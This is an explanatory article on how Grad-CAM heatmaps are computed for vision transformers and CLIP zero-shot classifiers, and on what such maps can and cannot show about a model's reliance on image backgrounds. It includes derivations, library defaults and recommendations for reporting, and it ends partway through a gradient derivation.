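# Grad-CAM on vision transformers and zero-shot image classifiers, and what its heatmaps show about reliance on background

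## What Grad-CAM, vision transformers and zero-shot classifiers are

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. It produces a heatmap that scores each region of the image by how much it contributes to one chosen output, such as the score for the label "waterbird". *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional neural networks, then the dominant kind of image classifier. Researchers now also apply it to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of square patches, and to models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with written labels.

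People often use these heatmaps to check whether a classifier recognises an object or only the surroundings in which the object tends to appear. For example, a heatmap for "waterbird" that highlights the lake but not the bird may suggest that the model has learned to recognise lakes. Whether that follows depends on how the heatmap is computed and on how one defines relying on the background.

### Feature maps and class activation mapping

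A convolutional network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which slides a set of small filters over its input. A filter outputs a high number wherever the input matches the pattern it learned in training. Its outputs form a grid called a feature map, whose cells correspond to regions of the image. Each layer produces one feature map per filter, and these maps are the layer's channels. Channels in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and those in late layers to things like beaks or wheels. In late layers the grid is much coarser than the image. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, once a standard network, has a grid of 14 by 14 cells.

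*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a feature map as showing where a visual pattern is present. On its own, the map isn't specific to any label, so a channel that responds to water has high values over water whether or not water affects the score for "waterbird".

Their method, class activation mapping (CAM), supplies the missing link for networks with a particularly simple ending. Such a network averages each feature map of its last convolutional layer into one number, then computes the score for a class as a weighted sum of those numbers. Write $A^k_p$ for the value of channel $k$ in grid cell $p$, and $w_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to the class in question. Leaving out the constant that turns a sum into an average, the class score is

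$$S = \sum_k w_k \Big(\sum_p A^k_p\Big) = \sum_p \Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_p\Big).$$

Swapping the order of the two sums is the whole trick. The bracket on the right is the value of the heatmap in cell $p$, and the cells add up exactly to the class score. (The split is exact over cells of the grid, not over pixels, because each cell responds to a fairly wide area of the image.)

The maps located objects well, even though the networks had been trained without object locations. On the ImageNet localisation task, which asks for a box around the object, Zhou and colleagues reached a top-5 error of 37.1%, against 34.2% for AlexNet, a network trained with boxes. But CAM only works on networks with that simple ending. For other networks, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the last layers with averaging and retrain, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two points.

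### How Grad-CAM computes its map

Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients, so the network can stay as it is. The gradient of an output with respect to some number inside the network is the rate at which the output would change if that number rose slightly. The user picks a target score $y^c$, usually the score for class $c$ before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities), and a target layer with feature maps $A^k$ of $Z$ cells each. The weight of channel $k$ is its gradient averaged over the grid:

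$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_p}.$$

The heatmap is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. On a network with CAM's simple ending, the gradient is the same in every cell of a channel, and Selvaraju and colleagues prove that $\alpha_k^c$ then equals CAM's weight up to a constant. On any other network, the weights are a local approximation for small changes around the current image, and the averaging discards information about where on the grid the gradient was large.

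A small example shows the two ingredients at work. Take a 2 by 2 grid with two channels. A "feathers" channel has the value 4 at top left, where the bird is, and a "water" channel has the value 2 at bottom right. All other cells are zero. Suppose the gradients for "waterbird" give feathers a weight of 0.5 and water a weight of −0.25:

$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - 0.25\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

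The heatmap falls on the bird. Now keep the image and both feature maps, but suppose the model had weights of 0.1 for feathers and 0.5 for water:

$$0.1\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + 0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This heatmap peaks on the water, although the feathers channel is twice as active as the water channel. For display, software usually stretches the map to the image's size and rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. The brightest cell is then 1 in both cases, so the colours no longer show how large the contributions were.

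Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the features that raise the score, and they expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. In their ablation, the ReLU reduced top-1 localisation error on ImageNet from 74.98% to 59.65%. That test scores a map by how well it covers the labelled object, so the result is evidence that the ReLU helps to find objects, but not that the discarded cells were unimportant to the model. The paper also describes how to see these cells by flipping the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the first case above, the resulting map highlights only the water, whose removal would raise the score.

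A more direct check is to cover parts of the image and record how far the score drops. Selvaraju and colleagues did this on 2,510 images and compared the results with the heatmaps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods they tested, but its agreement with the results of covering the image was still weak.

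### Vision transformers

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, an architecture built for text, to images with as few changes as possible. One of the most common versions is ViT-B/16, where B stands for "Base" and 16 is the width of a patch in pixels. It processes an image of 224 by 224 pixels as follows.

1. The model cuts the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, which makes 196. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values, or 768 numbers.
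2. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector of width 768, the patch token. (That this equals the number of colour values in a patch is a coincidence of the sizes.)
3. The model puts one extra vector at the front of the sequence, the class token. It has no place in the image and starts out the same for every image.
4. It adds a learned position vector to each token, since nothing else in the sequence records where a patch came from. The result is a table of 197 tokens by 768 numbers.
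5. Twelve layers update the table in turn. Each has a self-attention step, which moves information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network that processes every token separately.
6. The model reads its answer from the class token as it leaves the last layer. In an ordinary classifier, a final linear map turns this one vector into class scores.

Self-attention is where the transformer differs most from a convolutional network. From each token the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all tokens by taking dot products, and a softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. The new content for that token is the sum of all the values under those weights. In symbols, with the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices $\mathbf{q}$, $\mathbf{k}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of width $D_h$,

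$$\mathrm{SA}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathbf{q}\mathbf{k}^{\top}/\sqrt{D_h}\big)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Each layer of ViT-B/16 runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head uses vectors of width 64, and the layer combines the heads' outputs into a vector of width 768 for each token.

Neither step in a layer overwrites the tokens. Each adds its output to what was already there, an arrangement known as a residual connection:

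$$\mathbf{z}'_{\ell} = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}, \qquad \mathbf{z}_{\ell} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_{\ell})) + \mathbf{z}'_{\ell}.$$

Here MSA is multi-head attention, MLP is the small network and LN is a normalisation that keeps the numbers in a steady range. Because of the additions, a patch token keeps some information about its own patch while it gathers information from other tokens.

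In a convolutional network, information spreads outwards a little with each layer, whereas in a transformer any patch can draw on any other from the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers do attend to most of the image. In deeper layers, attention typically draws information from farther away. This matters for heatmaps because, by the late layers, the token at the lake's position may carry a good deal of information about the bird.

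The class token brings a further complication. Patch tokens affect the answer only through the keys and values that the class token draws on, and after the last attention step nothing reads them again. The 196 patch tokens that leave layer twelve could take any values at all without changing the prediction. (Some transformers have no class token and average the patch tokens instead; for them this does not hold.)

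Grad-CAM can be applied to a vision transformer by treating its patch tokens as feature maps. The values of entry number $k$ across all 196 patch tokens can be arranged on the 14 by 14 grid, which gives them the same shape as a feature map of VGG-16, although no filter produced them. A transformer block contains several sets of values that can be arranged this way, so anyone who computes a heatmap has to choose a layer, a tensor and a way of weighting it. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists different options for each.

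### CLIP and zero-shot classification

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes, with one set of final weights for each. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model developed at OpenAI that has no such list. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder, which can be a ViT-B/16, turns a picture into a vector. The text encoder, also a transformer, turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length (512 for the ViT-B/16 version). The image vector, or embedding, comes from the class token alone. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the final-layer patch tokens are not used in CLIP's training.

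Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the web as training data. To get wide coverage, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Training was contrastive, meaning that the model learned to tell true pairs from false ones. At each step, it computed the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, about a billion combinations. The loss measured how well the model picked the right text for each image and the right image for each text, so reducing it pushed the similarity of true pairs up and that of the others down.

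The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and it does not depend on their lengths.

To classify an image, the user writes a text for each candidate label. The usual template is "A photo of a {label}.", which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare label. Captions on the web are rarely single words, and a bare word can be ambiguous: ImageNet has cranes that fly and cranes that lift steel. CLIP then computes the cosine between the image embedding $u$ and each text embedding $t_k$, multiplies it by a scale $s$ and applies a softmax over the labels:

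$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s\cos(u,t_k))}{\sum_j \exp(s\cos(u,t_j))}.$$

The model learned the scale during training, with a cap of 100. A scale that large turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.28 with "a photo of a waterbird" and 0.25 with "a photo of a landbird". At a scale of 100, the difference becomes 3, and the softmax gives "waterbird" a probability of about 95%. If the landbird cosine were 0.27, the probability would be about 73%. The waterbird cosine is 0.28 in both cases because it depends only on the image and that text, while the probability also depends on the user's other labels.

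This procedure is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training examples for the labels. In 2021 the best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly, matching a ResNet-50 trained on 1.28 million labelled examples. Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to mean that the model has not trained on the dataset, not that its training data lacked those kinds of object. CLIP trained on 400 million web images, which presumably included many ducks, most of them on water.

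CLIP's training objective also doesn't separate an object from its surroundings. It matches whole images with whole texts, and the caption for a photo of a duck may well mention the lake, so "a photo of a lake" is as legitimate a label as "a photo of a duck". CLIP is good at recognising scenes and can often identify roughly where a photograph was taken, which requires information from the background.

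### Spurious correlation and background reliance

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, meaning that the two variables go together by chance or because a third factor drives both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. Tidal range and the brightness of the night correlate because both follow the phase of the moon, but changing the tide would not make the night brighter. A spurious correlation can still be stable and useful, and a model could predict the tide from the brightness reasonably well.

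Machine learning researchers seldom use the causal definition. Bell and Wang surveyed the literature and found that researchers call a correlation spurious on one of four practical grounds: it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person would not use it, or it does social harm. The standard example is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a model trained on them may label a cow on a beach as a camel. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) defines a spurious correlation more formally as the association between a label and an attribute that is "non-predictive" of it. "Non-predictive" can only mean that the attribute does not determine the label, since in a skewed training set it predicts the label very well.

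For heatmaps, the most practical definition of a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between a label and a feature that does not define the label. Examples include water with waterbirds and snow with wolves, the latter from the often-repeated story of a classifier that confused wolves with huskies.

Background reliance is the degree to which a model's output changes when the background changes and the object does not. It is a property of the model, whereas a spurious correlation, as defined above, is a property of the data. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured background reliance in *Noise or Signal* by cutting objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Their measure is the difference between a model's accuracy when the new background comes from another picture of the same class and its accuracy when the background comes from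 a picture of a random class.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had an accuracy of 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6 points. Its accuracy on the original images was 96.2%. Cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy, so the comparison needs pasted images on both sides. The same architecture trained on a smaller set of ImageNet images, with nine broad classes, had a gap of 14.3 points. Reliance on background is therefore a property of the trained model rather than the architecture. The measure counts only changes of label, so it misses backgrounds that change the model's class scores but not its predicted label.

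### Using the background, being misled by it, and seeing it in a heatmap

Discussions of heatmaps often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the model uses the background, whether that use causes errors, and whether a heatmap shows that use.

Xiao and colleagues separated the first two image by image, by checking whether a model was right on the full picture, on the object over a random background, and on the background alone. Models trained on their nine classes needed the background for about 35% of the pictures, meaning that they got the full picture right but the object over a random background wrong. The original background caused few mistakes, so using it mostly helped on ordinary photographs. But when the researchers searched for the worst background for each object, 87.5% of objects had one that made the model name the background's class.

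Some authors use "harmful" in a stricter sense, for a spurious feature that is enough to trigger the label with no object present. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of images with controlled backgrounds, uses this definition and notes that people use context too. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) applies the same condition to ImageNet classifiers and confirms that such features exist there. A model that doesn't meet this condition can still mislabel an image because of the background, when the object alone leaves two labels nearly tied.

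In the 2 by 2 example, the heatmap doesn't show whether the model needs the water to classify the bird correctly. Suppose the score is the weighted sum of the two channels, so Grad-CAM's weights are exact. With weights of 0.1 and 0.5, the score for "waterbird" is 0.4 from the feathers plus 1 from the water, or 1.4. If the same bird is on dry land, the score falls to 0.4. If "landbird" scores 0.3 in both pictures, the model is right both times, and the water only makes it more confident. If "landbird" scores 0.9 in both, the model is wrong about the bird on dry land. The "waterbird" heatmap for the original picture is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the "landbird" score.

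A heatmap that highlights only the bird can also mislead. With weights of 0.5 and −0.25, the score is 1.5 with the water and 2 without it, so this model's output depends on the background. The ReLU sets the negative water cell to zero, so the map doesn't show that dependence.

Heatmaps can still help find bad cues. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and Grad-CAM maps for its predictions highlighted faces and hairstyles. That led them to check the training pictures, where 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, and accuracy on test pictures rose from 82% to 90%. The count and the retraining confirmed the bias that the heatmaps had suggested. Because the cue was on the person, checking only whether the heatmap stayed off the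 background would have missed this bias.

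## How Grad-CAM is computed on a transformer's patch embeddings

The steps below are the usual way to compute Grad-CAM on a vision transformer, with sizes given for ViT-B/16 and an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

### From a table of tokens to a heatmap

The first step is to choose a target layer, commonly the output of the first normalisation in the twelfth and last block. This output is the table of tokens that enters the last self-attention step, and it has 197 rows and 768 columns. The software runs the image through the model, stores this table and takes the target score from the model's output. For an ordinary classifier, the target is usually a class score before the softmax, while a classifier that uses written labels offers several candidates. Backpropagation then produces a second table of the same size, which holds the gradient of the score with respect to each of the 151,296 entries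 in the first.

The class token doesn't correspond to any part of the image, so its row is removed from both the activation and gradient tables. The other 196 rows correspond to the image patches, ordered from left to right and top to bottom, so each table can be reshaped into a 14 × 14 grid with 768 channels. The rest of the calculation is the same as for a convolutional network.

```
A = tokens after norm1 of block 12, for this image   # 197 x 768
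y = target score                                     # 1 number
G = gradient of y with respect to A                  # 197 x 768

drop the class token's row from A and G              # 196 x 768
reshape A and G into grids                           # 768 x 14 x 14

w[k] = mean of G[k] over the grid                    # 768 weights
L    = sum over k of w[k] * A[k]                     # 14 x 14
L    = relu(L)                                       # 14 x 14
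L    = (L - min(L)) / (max(L) - min(L))              # values 0 to 1
heatmap = enlarge L to the image                     # 224 x 224
```

Each cell covers one patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth contours of a published heatmap come from interpolation between cells, so any detail finer than a patch isn't real. Reshaping the tokens into a grid only rearranges them and, as Wall and colleagues point out, doesn't imply that the transformer represents space as a grid internally. By block twelve, the token at the lake's position has taken in information from other tokens through eleven rounds of attention.

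### What pytorch-grad-cam does by default

A widely used implementation is pytorch-grad-cam, an open-source library by Jacob Gildenblat and contributors. Its PyPI page, *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, lists `model.blocks[-1].norm1`, the layer in the recipe above, as a common choice for a ViT. The user must pass in the target layer and, for a transformer, a function that drops the class token and arranges the patch embeddings in a grid.

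If the user names no target, pytorch-grad-cam computes the heatmap for the highest-scoring category, according to its *Introduction*. So when the model misclassifies an image, the default heatmap is for the wrong label. If the model labels a waterbird on land "landbird", for example, the user has to request the "waterbird" heatmap separately.

AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite imagery, has a Grad-CAM module based on the library's code. After the ReLU, the module subtracts the lowest value in the map and divides by the highest plus 0.0000001. The constant keeps an all-zero map at zero, but a map whose highest value is only 0.00001 still gets a peak of 0.99, so a negligible contribution can look as strong as a large one. If the user passes several layers, the module rescales each layer's map before averaging them, so a layer with very weak contributions counts as much as one with strong ones.

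Two kinds of smoothing are also available, both off by default. One averages the maps for six versions of the image, flipped or not and at three brightness levels. The other replaces the weighted sum with the first principal component of the weighted channels, the single spatial pattern that accounts for the most variation in them. The package page recommends smoothing to reduce noise and to make the map "fit better on the objects", which is a good reason to leave it off when testing whether the model uses the background.

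### Why the output of the last block gives a blank map

For a ResNet, the pytorch-grad-cam page on PyPI recommends using the output of the last block. On a ViT, the output of block twelve, the equivalent layer, gives a blank map. The patch tokens don't affect the class score after the last attention step, so their gradients there are exactly zero, and so are all 768 weights. The documentation for MMPretrain, another toolkit, warns of this and uses the same layer as pytorch-grad-cam, which it calls `backbone.layers.11.ln1` (its numbering starts at zero).

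At the input to the last attention step, the patch tokens still affect the score. Take one attention head in block twelve and write $x_j$ for the normalised token of patch $j$, $k_j = W_K x_j$ for its key and $v_j = W_V x_j$ for its value. The class token has the query $q$ and gives patch $j$ the attention weight $a_j$. It receives the mixture $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$, where the sum runs over all tokens. If $g$ is the gradient of the target score with respect to $o$, the chain rule gives

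$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j} = a_j\Big(W_V^{\top} g + \frac{g\cdot(v_j - o)}{\sqrt{D_h}}\,W_K^{\top} q\Big).$$

The first term is the effect through the value, since changing the patch token changes the content that the class token receives. The second is the effect through the key, since changing the patch token also changes how much attention it gets. More attention to the patch raises the score if the patch's value is better for the score than the current attention-weighted mixture of values. With twelve heads, the full gradient is the sum of twelve such expressions. Each contains the factor $a_j$, so a patch that gets no attention from the class token in any head has a gradient of zero.

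### Models that pool or merge their patch tokens

In transformers that average the patch tokens at the end, every patch token has a direct path to the score, so the output of the last block works as a target layer. If only a linear map follows the averaging, Grad-CAM reduces to class activation mapping (CAM) and divides the score exactly among the cells, apart from a constant factor and the linear map's bias.

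Swin is a transformer that merges its patches in stages. At 224 pixels, it starts with a 56 by 56 grid of patches, each 4 by 4 pixels, and joins neighbouring tokens until 49 remain on a 7 by 7 grid. The Base version has 1,024 channels at that point. Swin has no class token to drop, but each cell of the final grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, four times the area of a ViT-B/16 patch, so a small bird and the water around it may share a cell.

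The two toolkits differ on Swin's target layer. MMPretrain's suggested layer is `backbone.norm3`, the final normalisation, while the one listed on PyPI is the first normalisation inside the last block. Inside a block, the normalised tokens feed only the attention step, and the residual connection carries the original tokens around it. A gradient taken at the first normalisation therefore leaves out whatever a token contributes along the residual path. This makes no difference in the last block of an ordinary ViT, because patch tokens there can affect the class token only through attention. In Swin and in the earlier blocks of a ViT, it omits part of a token's effect.

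The reshaping step also depends on the model. pytorch-grad-cam's *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* uses an example model with 145 tokens, one class token plus a 12 by 12 grid of patch tokens. DeiT, a ViT variant, has a second extra token for distillation (training on another model's outputs). Dropping only the class token would leave 197 tokens, one too many for a 14 by 14 grid, so the code would fail visibly.

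### Six tensors, two weightings and twelve heads

The method above is one of many options. Wall and colleagues list six tensors in each transformer block that could serve as Grad-CAM's feature maps. The last column of the table shows where the gradient is non-zero in block twelve of a ViT whose output is computed only from the class token.

| Tensor | Contents | Size in ViT-B/16 | Gradient in the last block |
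|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Tokens after the first normalisation | 197 × 768 | Non-zero for patch tokens |
| F2 | Attention weights of each head | 12 × 197 × 197 | Non-zero only in the class token's row |
| F3 | Output of each head, before the layer combines them | 12 × 197 × 64 | Zero for patch tokens |
| F4 | Tokens after the second normalisation | 197 × 768 | Zero for patch tokens |
| F5 | Output of the small two-layer network | 197 × 768 | Zero for patch tokens |
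| F6 | Tokens leaving the block | 197 × 768 | Zero for patch tokens |

Unlike the rest, F2 contains attention weights between pairs of tokens instead of features of a patch. To get a heatmap, one takes the class token's row, which has one weight for each patch, and treats the twelve heads as channels. In *Attention Guided CAM*, Leem and Seo chose attention scores because the class token's row of scores keeps the positions of the patches, while the token itself has no position. They multiply the scores by the positive gradients entry by entry and sum the results over all layers and heads.

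The weights can also be computed in two ways. The recipe averages the gradient over the 196 patch tokens. The alternative uses the gradient at the class token, so the weight of channel $k$ is the rate at which the score changes with entry $k$ of that token. In the last block, the alternative gives visible maps for F4, F5 and F6 instead of blank ones, which can look like a fix.

When Grad-CAM weights the final patch tokens by the class token's gradient, the heatmap shows which patch tokens point in the direction that the class token would have to move to raise the score. Replacing these patch tokens with random numbers would change the heatmap completely but leave the prediction the same. Cheng (2025) notes that training an ordinary classifier leaves these tokens untrained, although they aren't noise, since the same weights process the class token and the patches.

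For F2 and F3, the order of operations across heads also matters. Suppose one head contributes 2 at a water patch and another contributes −3. Adding the heads and then applying the ReLU gives 0. Applying the ReLU to each head and then adding them gives 2, so the heatmap highlights the water. Wall and colleagues list both orders as valid.

### One model, well over 100 maps

Twelve blocks, six tensors and two weightings make 144 combinations for a single ViT-B/16, not counting raw attention or the different ways of handling heads. Wall and colleagues describe "well over 100 plausible" maps. They computed a large set of them for one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that the model classified correctly, keeping the model and label the same. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like the inverse of the dog.

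The count somewhat overstates the variety, because F1 in one block is a normalised copy of F6 in the previous block, and several last-block combinations are blank. But the results still vary enough to make a casual reading unreliable, since someone could pick a map to support either the claim that this model relies on the dog or the claim that it doesn't.

No layer is right on all counts. In an early block, a patch token still mostly describes its own pixels, so its position means something. But many non-linear steps lie between it and the score, and the gradient describes only very small changes. In a late block the route to the score is short, but the tokens have mixed. (Wall and colleagues describe F1 as free of information from other patches. That holds in the first block, but not in the twelfth.)

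Intermediate layers often gave more plausible-looking maps than the last layer. This is a poor reason to choose one when studying reliance on background, because "plausible" here means that the map falls on the object, and selecting for that removes evidence of background reliance. It is safer to fix the layer before looking at any maps, or to show maps from several layers.

### What averaging the gradient loses

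Whichever layer and tensor are used, Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, which is its gradient averaged over the patches. Suppose a channel responds to white texture and has the value 2 on both a patch of plumage and a patch of surf. The gradient of the "waterbird" score with respect to this channel is +1 on the plumage and −1 on the surf. These average to 0, so the channel adds nothing to the heatmap, although the score depends on it in both patches.

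Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

$$L = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k,$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In the example this gives 2 on the bird and −2 on the water, though the usual ReLU would still hide the −2.

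Averaging the gradients can also make a region appear to contribute when it doesn't. Suppose a channel has a value of 1 and a gradient of 1 on the bird, and a value of 3 and a gradient of 0 on the water.

| | Bird patch | Water patch |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average weight 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| HiResCAM | 1 | 0 |

In a transformer, Grad-CAM's map can easily peak on the water even when small changes there have no effect on the score. At the last attention step, the gradient for each patch contains its attention weight $a_j$, and averaging over patches discards the differences between these weights. A water patch to which the class token gives zero attention weight can therefore still be bright on the map if it has high values in the channels with a large average gradient. Reading such a heatmap as evidence of background reliance would be a mistake.

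Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, showed the same failure in a convolutional network. They trained a VGG-16 with part of its first dense layer fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels (24% of the image) could not affect the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.4% without the mask. They then gave it pictures containing two objects of the same class, one in the masked rows and one above them.

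The researchers measured how much of each map lay in the invisible strip, as a ratio of Euclidean norms. Grad-CAM averaged 22.7% on one set of pictures and 21.6% on the other, while HiResCAM had 0.0% on both. A uniform map would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM put less heat on the strip than a uniform map would, but still a good deal on pixels that the network could not use.

Grad-CAM can also make the opposite error and hide the background's contribution. In one of Draelos and Carin's examples, the Grad-CAM map suggests that a network recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while the HiResCAM map shows contributions from other parts of the picture.

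Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly the locations that raise the score if the network ends in a single fully connected layer and the target layer is the last convolutional one. The score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The gradients are the weights, so HiResCAM's cells add up to the score minus that constant. On a ViT, the target layer feeds into a softmax over attention scores, a normalisation and a two-layer network, so the products of gradient and activation no longer add up to the score. The only part of the guarantee that still holds is that a patch with zero gradient gets zero heat.

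Whether HiResCAM is better on transformers therefore has to be measured. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on a ViT-based classifier for breast MRI scans. Grad-CAM did better, in that removing patches in the order of its map reduced the model's confidence faster. This result comes from one model on one task, with an accuracy of only 57%, but it shows that the proof for convolutional networks can't simply be carried over to transformers.

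### What papers report, and what they should

With so many choices, "we used Grad-CAM" doesn't specify how a heatmap was computed. To see how much more detail researchers usually give, Wall and colleagues searched for papers from 2021 onwards in the proceedings of major computer vision conferences, NeurIPS and the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened about 550 candidates, found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer, and sorted those by the sources each paper gave for its method.

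| What the paper offers as its basis | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or variants designed for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification of its own, or prior work it explicitly follows | 26 |
| A work that justifies the adaptation, without saying that it uses that method | 18 |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code repository | 17 |
| No earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 |

Of the papers, 58% cited only the convolutional methods, and 15% justified their adaptation or cited a source that did. The 26 papers in the 15% group contain 13 distinct adaptations, six built on token features and seven on attention maps. Five of the 13 are described without specifying exactly which tensor they use.

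The categories record citations, which are an imperfect measure of reproducibility. A paper that cites only the original Grad-CAM might still name its layer in an appendix, and one that cites pytorch-grad-cam and names its target layer could be easier to reproduce than one that cites a vague adaptation. The sample also covers only a few venues. Still, 135 of the 175 papers used Grad-CAM only for illustration, which gives authors little reason to document it carefully.

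The missing details matter most when a heatmap serves as evidence, for instance that a model's prediction depends on a lesion and not on the edge of the scan. In such cases, Wall and colleagues ask authors to state the tensor and the layer, the target score and whether it comes before or after the softmax, how the class token is treated, how tokens map back to the image, and every dimension over which the method averages or sums, including heads. They also ask authors to claim only what the tensor can support. A map built from attention weights, for example, shows how the class token connects to the patches, but not which patch features raise the score.

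Given the defaults of pytorch-grad-cam, it also helps to report whether the label was the true one or the model's own prediction, whether smoothing was on, how the software rescaled the map, and which version of the library produced it. For the standard recipe, this description would be enough: "We used pytorch-grad-cam 1.5.7 to compute Grad-CAM on the output of the first normalisation in block 12 of ViT-B/16, at 224 pixels. The target was the score of the true class before the softmax. We removed the class token and averaged the gradients over the 196 patch tokens. We then applied ReLU, rescaled the map for each image to between 0 and 1, and enlarged it bilinearly from 14 by 14, without smoothing."

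## How the heatmap for a zero-shot label is produced

For a zero-shot label, the embedding of a text such as "a photo of a waterbird" replaces the weights an ordinary classifier would have for that class. This vector stays constant while the heatmap is computed. Backpropagation runs from the target score through the image embedding and back through the image encoder to the target layer. From there, Grad-CAM works as it does on any vision transformer.

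The user still has to choose the target score. It can be the cosine similarity between the image and one label, the probability of that label among the candidate labels, or the difference between two labels' similarities to the image. These scores can give different heatmaps for the same image and model.

Here $f$ is the image embedding before CLIP rescales it to length one, $t_k$ is the text vector of label $k$, which has length one, and $r_k$ is the cosine between $f$ and $t_k$. As before, CLIP multiplies the cosines by $s$ before the softmax.

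### Cosine similarity to one text

For a single label, the cosine is $r = t\cdot f/|f|$. The gradient of $t\cdot f$ is $t$, and the gradient of $1/|f|$ is $-f/|f|^3$, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla_f r = \frac{t}{|f|} - \frac{(t\cdot f)\,f}{|f|^3} = \frac{1}{|f|}\Big(t - r\,\frac{f}{|f|}\Big).$$

The gradient of the cosine with respect to the image embedding $f$ is the unit-length text vector $t$ minus its component along $f$, divided by the length of $f$. That component is subtracted because changing the length of $f$ doesn't change the cosine. At a cosine of 0.28, the component has a length of only 0.28, so the gradient points mostly along $t$.

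The resulting map shows whatever raises the image's similarity to the text, including features that also raise its similarity to every other label. A beak probably makes a picture more similar to both "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", so it can be bright on both maps without helping the model choose between the labels. Zhao and colleagues use this similarity as the target when they test Grad-CAM on CLIP. This target suits image search, where the model ranks pictures by how well they match one text, with no rival labels.

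### Probability among rival labels

The probability of label $c$ is a softmax over the scaled cosines. It changes with its own cosine at the rate $s\,p_c(1-p_c)$ and with the cosine of any other label $k$ at the rate $-s\,p_c p_k$. Adding up these effects gives

$$\nabla_f p_c = s\,p_c\Big(\nabla_f r_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla_f r_k\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all labels, including $c$. The bracket is the gradient for label $c$ minus the probability-weighted average of all the labels' gradients. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same relation for ordinary classifiers. They point out that a feature that raises every label's score equally has a gradient of zero here, however large its effect on each score.

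Up to the final ReLU, Grad-CAM is linear in the gradient, so the maps combine in the same way. If $M_k$ is the map for cosine $r_k$ before the ReLU, the map for the probability is

$$s\,p_c\sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(M_c - M_k).$$

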